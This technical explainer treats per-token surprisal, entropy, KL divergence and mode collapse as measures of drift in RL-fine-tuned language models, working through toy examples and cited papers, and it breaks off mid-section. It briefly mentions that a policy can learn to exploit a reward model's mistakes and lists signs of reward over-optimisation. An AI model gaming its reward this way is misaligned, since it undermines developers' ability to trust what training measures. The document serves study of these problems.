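# Per-token surprisal and entropy as signs of distribution drift in language models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning

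## What do surprisal and entropy measure, and on whose text?

Surprisal and entropy are quantities from information theory that describe how predictable a text is to a language model. The surprisal of a token (a word or piece of a word) that has occurred is higher the lower the probability the model gave it. Entropy is the average surprisal to expect from the next token before it is known. Both take little extra computation, because a language model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes text. Researchers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward, therefore often plot one or both throughout a run.

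Researchers hope to use surprisal and entropy to track distribution drift, which is any change in the probabilities a model gives to texts, relative to a fixed earlier model. Drift is not itself a fault, since training must change some probabilities to have any effect. But a model may drift into giving almost the same answer every time, or into broken language, and an easily computed measure that could detect either problem would be very useful. One obstacle is that surprisal depends on both a text and the model that scores it, and published work combines these in at least four ways, often under the same name.

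### Tokens, surprisal and entropy

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far (the context) it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. That list is the next-token distribution. To write, a program draws one token at random according to the list, appends it to the context and repeats; this is sampling. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, accordingly writes the probability of a whole text as a product:

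p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability in its context:

s(xₜ) = −ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so the surprisal of a text is the total over its tokens. Some papers use base 2 and report bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so figures from different papers are comparable only when they are in the same unit.

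Token entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's own distribution:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), summed over the vocabulary

Take a context in which only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their surprisals are 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609 nats. Weighting each by its probability gives

H = 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.030 nats

The highest possible entropy for three tokens is ln 3, or 1.099, when all three are equally likely. The lowest is 0, when one token is certain. Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability. Reversing the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 makes the least likely token the most likely, but the entropy is still 1.030.

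If the model samples from this distribution many times, it picks the first token about half the time, the second about 30% of the time and the third about 20%, so the average surprisal of its picks approaches the same weighted sum as the entropy, 1.030. The same holds at every position of a longer text, so over a large enough batch, the average surprisal of a model's own samples matches the average entropy along those samples. In a single short text, the two averages can differ considerably, because picking the third token adds 1.609 to the total surprisal, while the entropy at that position is 1.030.

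The agreement also requires the program to sample from the same distribution used for scoring, but programs often don't. A temperature setting below 1 sharpens the distribution before sampling, and a setting above 1 flattens it. At temperature 0.5, the three probabilities become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the samples' average surprisal under the original distribution is 0.911 nats. The two averages are the same quantity only at temperature 1 with no other filter on sampling.

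Papers on reinforcement learning mostly report entropy rather than surprisal. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines both exactly as above and averages the entropy over every token position in a training batch. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly averages entropy over the answers that the model samples for a set of questions, and finds that an estimate from the training questions carries over well to unseen ones. Still, "the model's entropy" in such a paper is an average over particular prompts and the answers that followed.

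Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp( (1/n) Σ s(xₜ) )

Perplexity restates surprisal as a number of choices. In the example it is exp(1.030), or 2.80, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that perplexity is 1 for a model that predicts every token with certainty and infinite for one that gives the actual token zero probability. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) warns that a larger vocabulary raises perplexity artificially, because the model has more tokens to spread its probability over. Comparing a model with its earlier version avoids this problem, as long as both use the same vocabulary.

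### Four ways to fine-tune a model

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and trains it further. The model being trained is called the policy. Researchers compare the policy with a frozen reference model, usually the base model or the version they had at the start of the current training stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average surprisal of those answers under the model. The loss doesn't involve a reference model, though the model SFT produces often serves as the reference in later training.

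In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then writes answers and learns to produce more of those that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, the objective usually subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model. This distance is the KL divergence, an average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

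Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but needs no reward model or sampling. It measures how far the policy has raised the probability of the preferred and rejected answers relative to the reference model, and widens the gap between them. The loss depends only on this gap, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls further. Lambert describes this as a common outcome, and it raises the surprisal of the answers that people preferred.

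Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running tests on a program. The policy attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. According to Lambert, many recent RLVR runs drop the penalty for distance from the reference model, partly because these rewards are harder to exploit and partly to let the policy explore. Training then doesn't use the reference model, but a researcher can still load it afterwards and compare the policy with it.

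### Who scores whose text

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use notation that separates the scoring model from the text it scores. They write the model as a subscript on the perplexity and the response inside the brackets, and the response can come from the same model, another model or a human. A policy and a reference model can each score its own text or the other's, which gives four combinations that bear on drift.

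To see how differently they behave, suppose the reference model has the distribution from before, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and reinforcement learning moves the policy from there to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Suppose also that human writers use the three tokens with frequencies (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) at the same point in a text.

| Scorer | Text | Name | Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
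| Policy | The policy's own new samples | Entropy (at temperature 1) | How undecided is the policy as it writes? | 1.030 | 0.613 |
| Reference | The policy's new samples | Reference surprisal | How probable is the policy's text under the old model? | 1.030 | 0.816 |
| Policy | Fixed human text | Held-out surprisal | How well does the policy still predict ordinary writing? | 1.121 | 1.557 |
| Policy | The reference model's old samples | No settled name | How much probability does the policy still give to what the old model wrote? | 1.030 | 1.280 |

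All four numbers are average surprisals in nats and describe the same change, but two went down and two went up. The statement that "surprisal fell during training" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which model scored which text.

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text, without comparing that text to any outside standard. A policy that had learned to repeat one meaningless phrase with certainty would have an entropy near zero.

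Reference surprisal measures a policy's text against a separate model, and it can fall as the policy moves away from that model, although people tend to assume it must rise. In the example, the policy now mostly picks the token that the reference already favoured, so its text has a reference surprisal of 0.816, while the reference model's own text averages 1.030. This occurs in real models too. For two competition mathematics problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from both a base model and its RLVR-trained descendant, then scored them all with the base model. The trained model's answers matched the lower-surprisal part of the range that the base model's own answers covered.

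Held-out surprisal is measured on fixed text, so any change comes from the policy's probabilities and not from a change in what it writes. OpenAI used the same quantity as a training signal for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Lambert explains that its developers added a term rewarding high probability on ordinary documents from the original training data, to repair losses on standard language benchmarks. Maximising that term is the same as minimising held-out surprisal on those documents. The measure's weakness is that it covers only the probabilities the policy assigns to other people's text, which may not reflect how the policy itself writes.

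Scoring the reference model's old samples is the most sensitive of the four to what the policy has largely stopped producing. Suppose training had cut the third token's probability to 0.001. The reference model wrote that token a fifth of the time, so it would contribute 0.2 × 6.9, or about 1.4 nats, to the average. In the policy's own samples it would appear once in a thousand draws, and its loss would cause no distinctive change in entropy or reference surprisal. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which a related measure, also averaged over the initial model's outputs, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much skill a model lost on earlier tasks.

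The example covers a single position. In longer text, once the policy picks a different token from the reference model, every later token has a different context. Averages over the policy's text and the reference model's text therefore differ in the contexts they cover as well as in the tokens chosen. For example, a policy that learns to open every answer with a numbered plan will generate many tokens in contexts that rarely occur in the reference model's text.

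### Three kinds of drift

Distribution drift can mean at least three things, and a reader who has one of them in mind will easily misread evidence about another.

A policy narrows when it concentrates probability on fewer outputs. The toy policy above did this by moving probability towards outputs that already had high probability under the reference model, which researchers call sharpening. A policy can also narrow onto outputs that the reference model seldom produced, in which case entropy falls while reference surprisal rises.

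Loss of fluency is a decline in the quality of the language. Lambert lists repeated text, switching between languages and too many special characters among the signs that a policy has over-optimised its reward. A policy could lose fluency without its range of outputs narrowing, because it could produce different gibberish every time.

The third kind is a change of content that is neither of these, and it includes much of what post-training is meant to do. In an example from Lambert, the base model Llama 3.1 405B is given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with stray facts and scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replies in two sentences with the name and the dates of his terms. The probabilities have changed a lot, but few people would call the result damaged.

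The reversed distribution from earlier is a simple example of such a change. A policy at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has the same entropy as the reference model, 1.030, but the average surprisal of its text under the reference model has risen to 1.305. A reader can't tell from the surprisal alone whether the newly favoured token is a better answer or the start of nonsense.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is an extreme form of narrowing in which samples for the same prompt come to have nearly the same content. Because it is a property of many samples, it can't be seen in a single one. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore tests for it by drawing k independent responses to the same prompt from the policy and examining them as a group. If the policy has collapsed, the responses cluster around a few high-reward ones, and equally valid alternatives have disappeared.

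Inspecting responses one at a time will not reveal that a policy has collapsed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the outputs of a collapsed policy can each be of high quality, so rewards keep improving and every per-response score looks good. Surprisal is also a score for one response, and a low value doesn't show whether the policy has collapsed. A 200-token answer with an average surprisal of only 0.1 nats per token has a total surprisal of 20 nats, or a probability of about two in a billion. The policy will almost never write that exact answer twice, whether or not its answers all make the same point.

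Papers often fail to distinguish mode collapse from entropy collapse. Luo and colleagues and Hao and colleagues use "entropy collapse" for a rapid fall in the policy's average token entropy, and both link it to answers becoming more alike. *Evaluation Blindness* includes low entropy in its description of mode collapse. It seems better to keep the terms separate, because token entropy is averaged over next-token distributions, while mode collapse is judged by comparing finished answers. If the two are the same by definition, nobody can test whether entropy collapse predicts mode collapse.

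The words "equally valid" in the definition also matter, because a model can become less varied by giving fewer wrong answers, which is usually an improvement. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. By one measure of the effective number of distinct answers, the average fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after full post-training. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming tasks.

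Answers to the same prompt should be somewhat alike anyway, so measuring their similarity requires a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests and reported strong repetition within each model and similarity between different models. (Only the repetition within a model counts as mode collapse here.) In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the paper's baseline was responses to unrelated prompts, and almost any set of answers to a single prompt would be more alike than those. They argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after a stricter comparison. For a policy in training, a natural baseline is the reference model's own samples for the same prompts at the same temperature.

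## How do surprisal and entropy relate to KL divergence?

After the sharpening in the toy example, the policy's entropy was 0.613 nats and its text had a reference surprisal of 0.816. The gap between the two, 0.203, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the policy from the reference model, the same quantity that RLHF objectives penalise. At a single position the definition is

KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / ref(x)]

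where π(x) and ref(x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to token x, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits in two:

KL(π‖ref) = −Σ π(x) ln ref(x) − [−Σ π(x) ln π(x)]

The first part is the reference surprisal, which textbooks call the cross-entropy, and the bracket is the policy's entropy. Therefore

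KL(π‖ref) = reference surprisal − policy entropy

Part of the reference surprisal comes from the policy sampling its tokens at random. Subtracting the policy's entropy removes that part and leaves the part due to the difference between the two models. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

### Four changes to one distribution

The table applies the identity to four policies, all compared with the reference distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Before training, entropy and reference surprisal are both 1.030 and the KL divergence is 0.

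| Change | Policy | Entropy | Reference surprisal | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.613 | 0.816 | 0.203 |
| Reversal | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.030 | 1.305 | 0.275 |
| Collapse onto the rare token | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | 0.394 | 1.543 | 1.149 |
| Flattening | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.099 | 1.169 | 0.070 |

Sharpening lowers both entropy and reference surprisal, and the KL is positive because entropy falls further. In the collapse onto the rare token, entropy falls but reference surprisal rises, which makes the KL more than five times as large as under sharpening.

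Neither entropy nor reference surprisal alone determines the KL. The reversed policy has the same entropy as the reference model, yet its KL is 0.275. Now suppose a policy stops using the second token and gives the first and third probabilities of 0.633 and 0.367. Its text has a reference surprisal of about 1.03, the same as before training, but its entropy is 0.657 and its KL is 0.372. A plot of reference surprisal alone would stay flat while the policy dropped a token that used to appear 30% of the time.

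KL alone doesn't show what kind of drift occurred. The sharpened and reversed policies have similar KL from the reference model (0.203 and 0.275), but the first has lost 40% of its entropy and the second has lost none. Any two of surprisal, entropy and KL determine the third, so it makes sense to log at least two.

The table omits one combination, entropy up and reference surprisal down. If a policy starts as a copy of the reference model, its entropy and reference surprisal start at the same value. If entropy then rose above that value and reference surprisal fell below it, reference surprisal minus entropy would be negative. That difference is the KL divergence, which can't be negative. This rules out the combination only when the policy is compared with the reference model, so it can still occur between two checkpoints in the middle of a run. For example, when a policy moves from (0.05,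 0.05, 0.9) back to the reference distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its entropy rises from 0.394 to 1.030 while its reference surprisal falls from 1.543 to 1.030.

### From tokens to whole texts

The identity also holds when x stands for a whole text. A text's probability is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio of two models' probabilities for a text is a sum of log-ratios, one per token. Averaging that sum over the policy's texts gives the chain rule:

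KL over texts = Σₜ E[ KL between the two next-token distributions at position t ]

where the average E runs over contexts that the policy itself has written. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this decomposition because nobody can compute the left-hand side directly: it is a sum over infinitely many possible texts. At any one context, however, a program can compute the KL between the two next-token distributions exactly, and it then needs samples only for the contexts. Even so, the result is an estimate, and the simpler estimators can come out negative.

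A drastic change in a context that the policy seldom enters adds very little to the KL over whole texts. In a two-token example, the first token follows the sharpened distribution. If the policy picks the first or second token, it continues exactly as the reference model would. If it picks the third, it continues with the collapsed distribution, where the KL is 1.149. The policy picks the third token only 5% of the time, so the KL over whole texts is 0.203 + 0.05 × 1.149 = 0.260.

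KL adds up over positions, so longer texts have larger values. An average of 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats for a 1,000-token answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) treats the KL over whole sequences as the intended training penalty and notes that common software estimates it from token-level terms. A reported "KL of 0.05" could be per token or for a complete answer, and these are very different amounts of drift.

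Changes in answer length can also seem to produce the impossible combination of rising entropy and falling reference surprisal, if a total is compared with a per-token average. Suppose answers average 200 tokens before training, with a total entropy and a total reference surprisal of 200 nats each. After training they average 500 tokens, with a total entropy of 250 nats and a total reference surprisal of 300 nats. Total entropy has risen, while reference surprisal per token has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6 nats. But both totals have risen, and both per-token figures have fallen.

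A subtler version of this problem arises when researchers average within each answer and then across answers, which gives tokens in short answers more weight. For example, a model might give a one-token answer 90% of the time and otherwise a ten-token answer in which only the first token is uncertain. If the policy and reference model are identical, the true KL is 0. But this averaging gives an entropy of 0.296 nats and a surprisal of 0.118, and subtracting entropy from surprisal gives a "KL" of −0.178. The short answer is also the more probable one, so giving it extra weight lowers the average surprisal at the first position but not the entropy, which is the same for both answers. Dividing total surprisal and total entropy by the same total number of tokens avoids the problem and gives 0.171 for both.

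### Does a small KL keep entropy close to the reference?

If KL is small, the two models give similar probabilities to everything, so their entropies should be similar. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, relies on this idea. Its experiments compared OpenAI models on prompts that asked for random numbers. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning had collapsed onto a few answers on two of the prompts, while an RLHF model had not collapsed on the first of these. One explanation in the post is that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy's entropy close to the base model's. A footnote sketches a proof that KL limits the entropy difference, with the caveat that the constants may be too large for this to matter in practice.

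They usually are. The standard argument has two steps. It begins with the total variation distance T, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits T to at most √(KL/2). The second step, in the form that Jabbour and Datta (2023), in *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities*, attribute to Csiszár, turns T into a limit on the entropy difference:

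|difference in entropy| ≤ T ln(d − 1) + h(T)

Here d is the number of possible outcomes and h(T) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities T and 1 − T. Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference*, skip the intermediate step and prove the best possible bound of this kind. A simplified version of their result is

|difference in entropy| ≤ ln d × √(3 KL)

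For a vocabulary of d = 100,000 tokens, ln d is 11.5. At a KL of 0.01 nats, the simplified formula allows the entropy at one position to change by 2.0 nats, and the sharper formula allows about 0.8. Many policies start with less than 0.8 nats of entropy per token, so even the sharper formula doesn't rule out the policy losing all its entropy.

These limits describe the worst case, which for Reeb and Wolf is a pair of models that each put some probability on one token and spread the rest evenly over all the others. Real next-token distributions look nothing like that, so a KL of 0.01 normally comes with a much smaller change in entropy, although this is an observation about language models that the bound doesn't guarantee.

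The bound is even weaker for whole texts. There are d = 100,000²⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, so ln d is about 2,300. Once the KL exceeds a third of a nat, the simplified formula permits a difference larger than the maximum possible entropy, so it rules nothing out. Reeb and Wolf show that a better proof cannot fix this, because the smallest KL compatible with any fixed entropy difference shrinks towards zero as the number of outcomes grows. Applying the bound at each position and then averaging avoids the huge d, but it compares the two models only in contexts from the policy's own text, so it doesn't cover the reference model's entropy along the different texts it would generate.

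A small entropy difference puts no limit on the KL divergence. If the reference model assigns probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to three tokens and the policy assigns (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), their entropies are identical but the KL is 4.4 nats. Entropy can therefore stay flat during training even if what the policy writes changes completely.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL isn't symmetric. The version used so far averages over the policy's text, and researchers call it reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's text instead, and it splits in the same way:

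KL(ref‖π) = policy's surprisal on the reference model's samples − reference model's entropy

The second term stays constant during training because the reference model is frozen, so any rise in the policy's surprisal on the old samples raises forward KL by the same amount. In the sharpening example, that surprisal rose from 1.030 to 1.280, so the forward KL is 0.250. Reverse KL can't be tracked this way because both of its terms change during training.

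Forward KL becomes large when the policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference model often produces. If the policy again cuts the third token from 0.2 to 0.001 and keeps the other two in proportion, forward KL is 0.88. It rises to 2.26 at a probability of one in a million and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Reverse KL is 0.22 in both cases and cannot exceed ln(1/0.8) here, or about 0.223. Reverse KL does become large when the policy often writes something to which the reference model gave almost no probability.

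Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL in which the distribution behind the example answers replaces the reference model. By the same reasoning, held-out surprisal on human text is the entropy of human writing plus the forward KL from human writing to the policy. In the toy example, the human frequencies have an entropy of 1.089, so the rise in held-out surprisal from 1.121 to 1.557 means that forward KL rose from 0.032 to 0.468. Nobody knows the exact entropy of real human writing, but it is constant, so it cancels when a researcher compares two checkpoints on the same text.

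Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as this forward KL. They prove that supervised fine-tuning keeps it below a fixed limit, while RLVR lets it grow without limit because the reward depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning text before it. They also prove that any cap on language drift lowers the highest expected reward a policy can reach. The theorems are correct for this definition, but the definition covers more than strange language. A policy that wrote flawless English in a single style would have a very large forward KL, since it would give almost no probability to everything else people write. Their third theorem depends on this, because the best policy under their reward puts all its probability on one answer, which alone makes the forward KL infinite.

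Textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a region of high probability, such as one way of solving a problem. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in reinforcement learning to reverse KL. It describes forward KL as the ideal remedy but intractable, because it requires samples from the target distribution. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also argues for replacing the standard reverse-KL term in RLVR with other divergences.

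*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this intuition is misleading. The intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so it covers both badly if it minimizes forward KL and settles on one if it minimizes reverse KL. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so the exact minimum of either divergence is the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore think the important question is what the target looks like.

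I would not infer that direction is irrelevant in practice, since actual training stops well short of the exact minimum.

A policy learns only from text it samples, so if it has stopped producing one kind of answer, nothing in its samples will bring that answer back. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL as the penalty when training the small model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. Reverse KL gave better results, and the paper's explanation is that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for the task.

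### A KL penalty contains an entropy bonus

The usual objective for RLHF, and for RLVR runs that keep the penalty, is

maximise E[R] − β KL(π‖ref)

where R is the reward for an answer, the average runs over the policy's answers, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Substituting the identity for KL turns two terms into three:

maximise E[R] − β × (reference surprisal) + β × (policy entropy)

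The penalty therefore pushes the policy towards text that is probable under the reference model and, through an entropy bonus, towards varied output. Without the reward or the entropy bonus, the best policy would always write the reference model's single most probable text, whereas with the entropy bonus alone it would choose tokens uniformly at random.

The KL penalty gives entropy and reference surprisal the same weight, β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each its own coefficient, so that a developer can encourage more variety without tying the policy more tightly to the reference model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with a version of DPO built on this objective, and its two-sentence stories about a doctor varied more than those from ordinary DPO. Raising the sampling temperature of the ordinary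 DPO model to 1.4 also increased variety, but filled the text with non-words.

Training software may not optimise the formula that developers intend. Shah and colleagues show that if a program adds the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities directly to the training loss, the gradient from that term averages to zero. The KL penalty then has no effect on average, even though it is enabled in the run's settings. Training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way was unstable at several values of β. Subtracting the same log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, and those runs were stable.

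### The best policy can have a single peak

Assume now that training works perfectly. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where y is a complete answer and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write out the KL between any policy π and this π*. It equals KL(π‖ref) − E[R]/β + ln Z, and rearranging gives

E[R] − β KL(π‖ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

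The left side is the objective. On the right, only the last term depends on the policy, and it is largest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Training with a reverse-KL penalty is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL to the target π*.

GX-Chen and colleagues examine that target by comparing two answers, which makes Z cancel:

ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

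The odds in favour of the higher-reward answer grow by a factor of e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. With a difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, that factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues use a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, and in their example the factor exceeds 10⁴³.

We can see how quickly this takes effect by treating the toy distribution's three tokens as three complete answers and giving the rarest one a reward 0.1 higher than the other two.

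| β | Best policy | Entropy | Reference surprisal | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.490, 0.294, 0.216) | 1.041 | 1.042 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | (0.372, 0.223, 0.405) | 1.069 | 1.178 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998) | 0.002 | 1.609 | 1.607 |

Every row uses the same reward and the same form of penalty. At β = 0.1, the best policy has more entropy than the reference model, because raising the probability of a rare answer makes the distribution more even. At β = 0.01, the best policy has almost no entropy.

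Preference data produces the same effect in RLHF. Slocum and colleagues consider a question on which 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, with a reference model that gives both the same probability. At β of 0.1, the best policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and the effect is stronger at lower values.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term, which KL regularisation only counteracts. The formula supports the second explanation. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers, so the penalty keeps the probability of other answers above zero. Slocum and colleagues are right that tying the two coefficients together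 makes diversity harder to achieve, but removing the penalty would not restore it.

In RLVR, correct answers usually all receive the same reward, so the exponential factor cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the best policy therefore keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model uses one valid method a hundred times as often as another, so does the best policy, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio. In the limit of a very weak penalty, the best policy is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. Its KL from the reference model is −ln P, where P is the reference model's chance of a correct answer. If the reference model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, this KL is 4.6 nats for the whole answer, regardless of the answer's length.

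Actual runs can narrow further than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across various values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The target distribution keeps both numbers in their original proportions, so it can't by itself explain why a run would lose one completely. But the objective penalises that loss only slightly. If the base model had chosen 1 in 70% of cases, a policy that always wrote 1 would have a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, from the best policy. With β at 0.001, that lowers the objective by 0.00036, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Random variation between training batches could easily outweigh such a small penalty.

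The proposed remedy changes the reward. Each answer above a quality threshold gets a bonus of β times its surprisal under the reference model minus that of one common good answer. This makes all good answers equally probable in the target distribution. On the 1-or-2 task, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. The results on open-ended questions were less clear. Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer with the forward-KL version of the method and 3.96 with the standard algorithm, GRPO. But embedding-based semantic diversity was 0.193 for both, below the base model's 0.220.

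### Can a KL penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that the best policy can't become deterministic, because it multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so every answer the reference model could produce keeps some probability. This is true but has little practical value. In the last row of the table above, two of the three answers still have positive probability, but 16 samples would almost certainly include neither.

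*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the condition under which the best policy gives nearly all its probability to one strategy. If the reference model uses a strategy 10% of the time, the best policy uses it at least 99% of the time when its reward is higher than every other strategy's by at least 6.8 times β. When β is 0.01, that is an advantage of only 0.068.

A large enough β keeps the policy close to the reference model but lowers the reward. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising β to 0.04 in GRPO training on mathematics delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy. In RLVR runs without the penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer gets the same score as one that varies among all the correct answers.

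A policy can lose much of its variety while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. Suppose the reference model, when asked for a story, chooses among ten themes equally often, and after training the policy writes about only one of them, with its prose otherwise unchanged. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then ln 10, or about 2.3 nats per story. In a 200-token story, that averages about 0.01 nats per token, which would look like almost no drift on a training plot.

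## Why does token entropy usually fall during reinforcement learning, and when does it rise?

In most RLVR runs that have neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, token entropy drops steeply at the start and then stays low. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models for 2,400 gradient steps each. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. But fairly small changes to the training settings can make entropy rise instead.

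### How one token changes the entropy

A language model gives each token v a score z_v, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_i)

Training changes the logits. If it raises one of them by a small amount ε, that token's probability rises by ε p_v (1 − p_v), and every other token i loses ε p_i p_v. Entropy is the average surprisal, so to first order it changes by the sum of each token's surprisal times its change in probability. (The surprisals change as well, but those effects cancel because the probabilities still add up to 1.) This gives

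change in entropy = ε p_v [(1 − p_v) s_v − Σ p_i s_i over the other tokens] = ε p_v (s_v − H)

Raising a token's logit therefore lowers the entropy H if the token's surprisal is below H, and raises the entropy if the surprisal is above H. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) state the same condition as a probability threshold, e^(−H), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*.

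If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at some position, the entropy is 0.802 nats, so the threshold probability is e^(-0.802), or about 0.449.

| Probability | Surprisal | Effect of raising this logit alone | Effect of rewarding this token when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.357 | −0.312 | −0.141 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 | +0.162 | +0.332 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | +0.150 | +0.321 |

The third column is p(s − H), the change in entropy per unit of ε. Its entries sum to zero because raising all three logits equally would not change the probabilities. The last column is for the update that training actually makes.

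### Why rewards usually lower entropy

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the most common RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its logit by ηA, where η is the step size, and also lowers every token's logit, including the sampled token's, by ηA times that token's probability. The last column of the table shows the resulting change in entropy per unit of ηA.

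If every token led to the same average reward, entropy would have no tendency to fall, at least to first order. The common explanation that entropy falls because the policy mostly samples likely tokens, and so mostly reinforces them, is therefore incomplete. In the example, the policy samples the first token 70% of the time, but rewarding either of the other tokens raises entropy by more than twice as much as rewarding the first lowers it. The three effects average to zero when weighted by how often the policy samples each token. Luo et al. and Wang et al. prove that this is true of any distribution.

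Entropy falls when the likely tokens also earn higher rewards. Suppose answers are correct 80% of the time after the first token and 30% of the time after either of the others. The average reward is then 0.65, so the average advantage (without dividing by the standard deviation) is +0.15 for the first token and −0.35 for the others. The expected change in entropy is −0.049 per unit of η. If the success rates are swapped, the expected change is +0.049.

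Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance:

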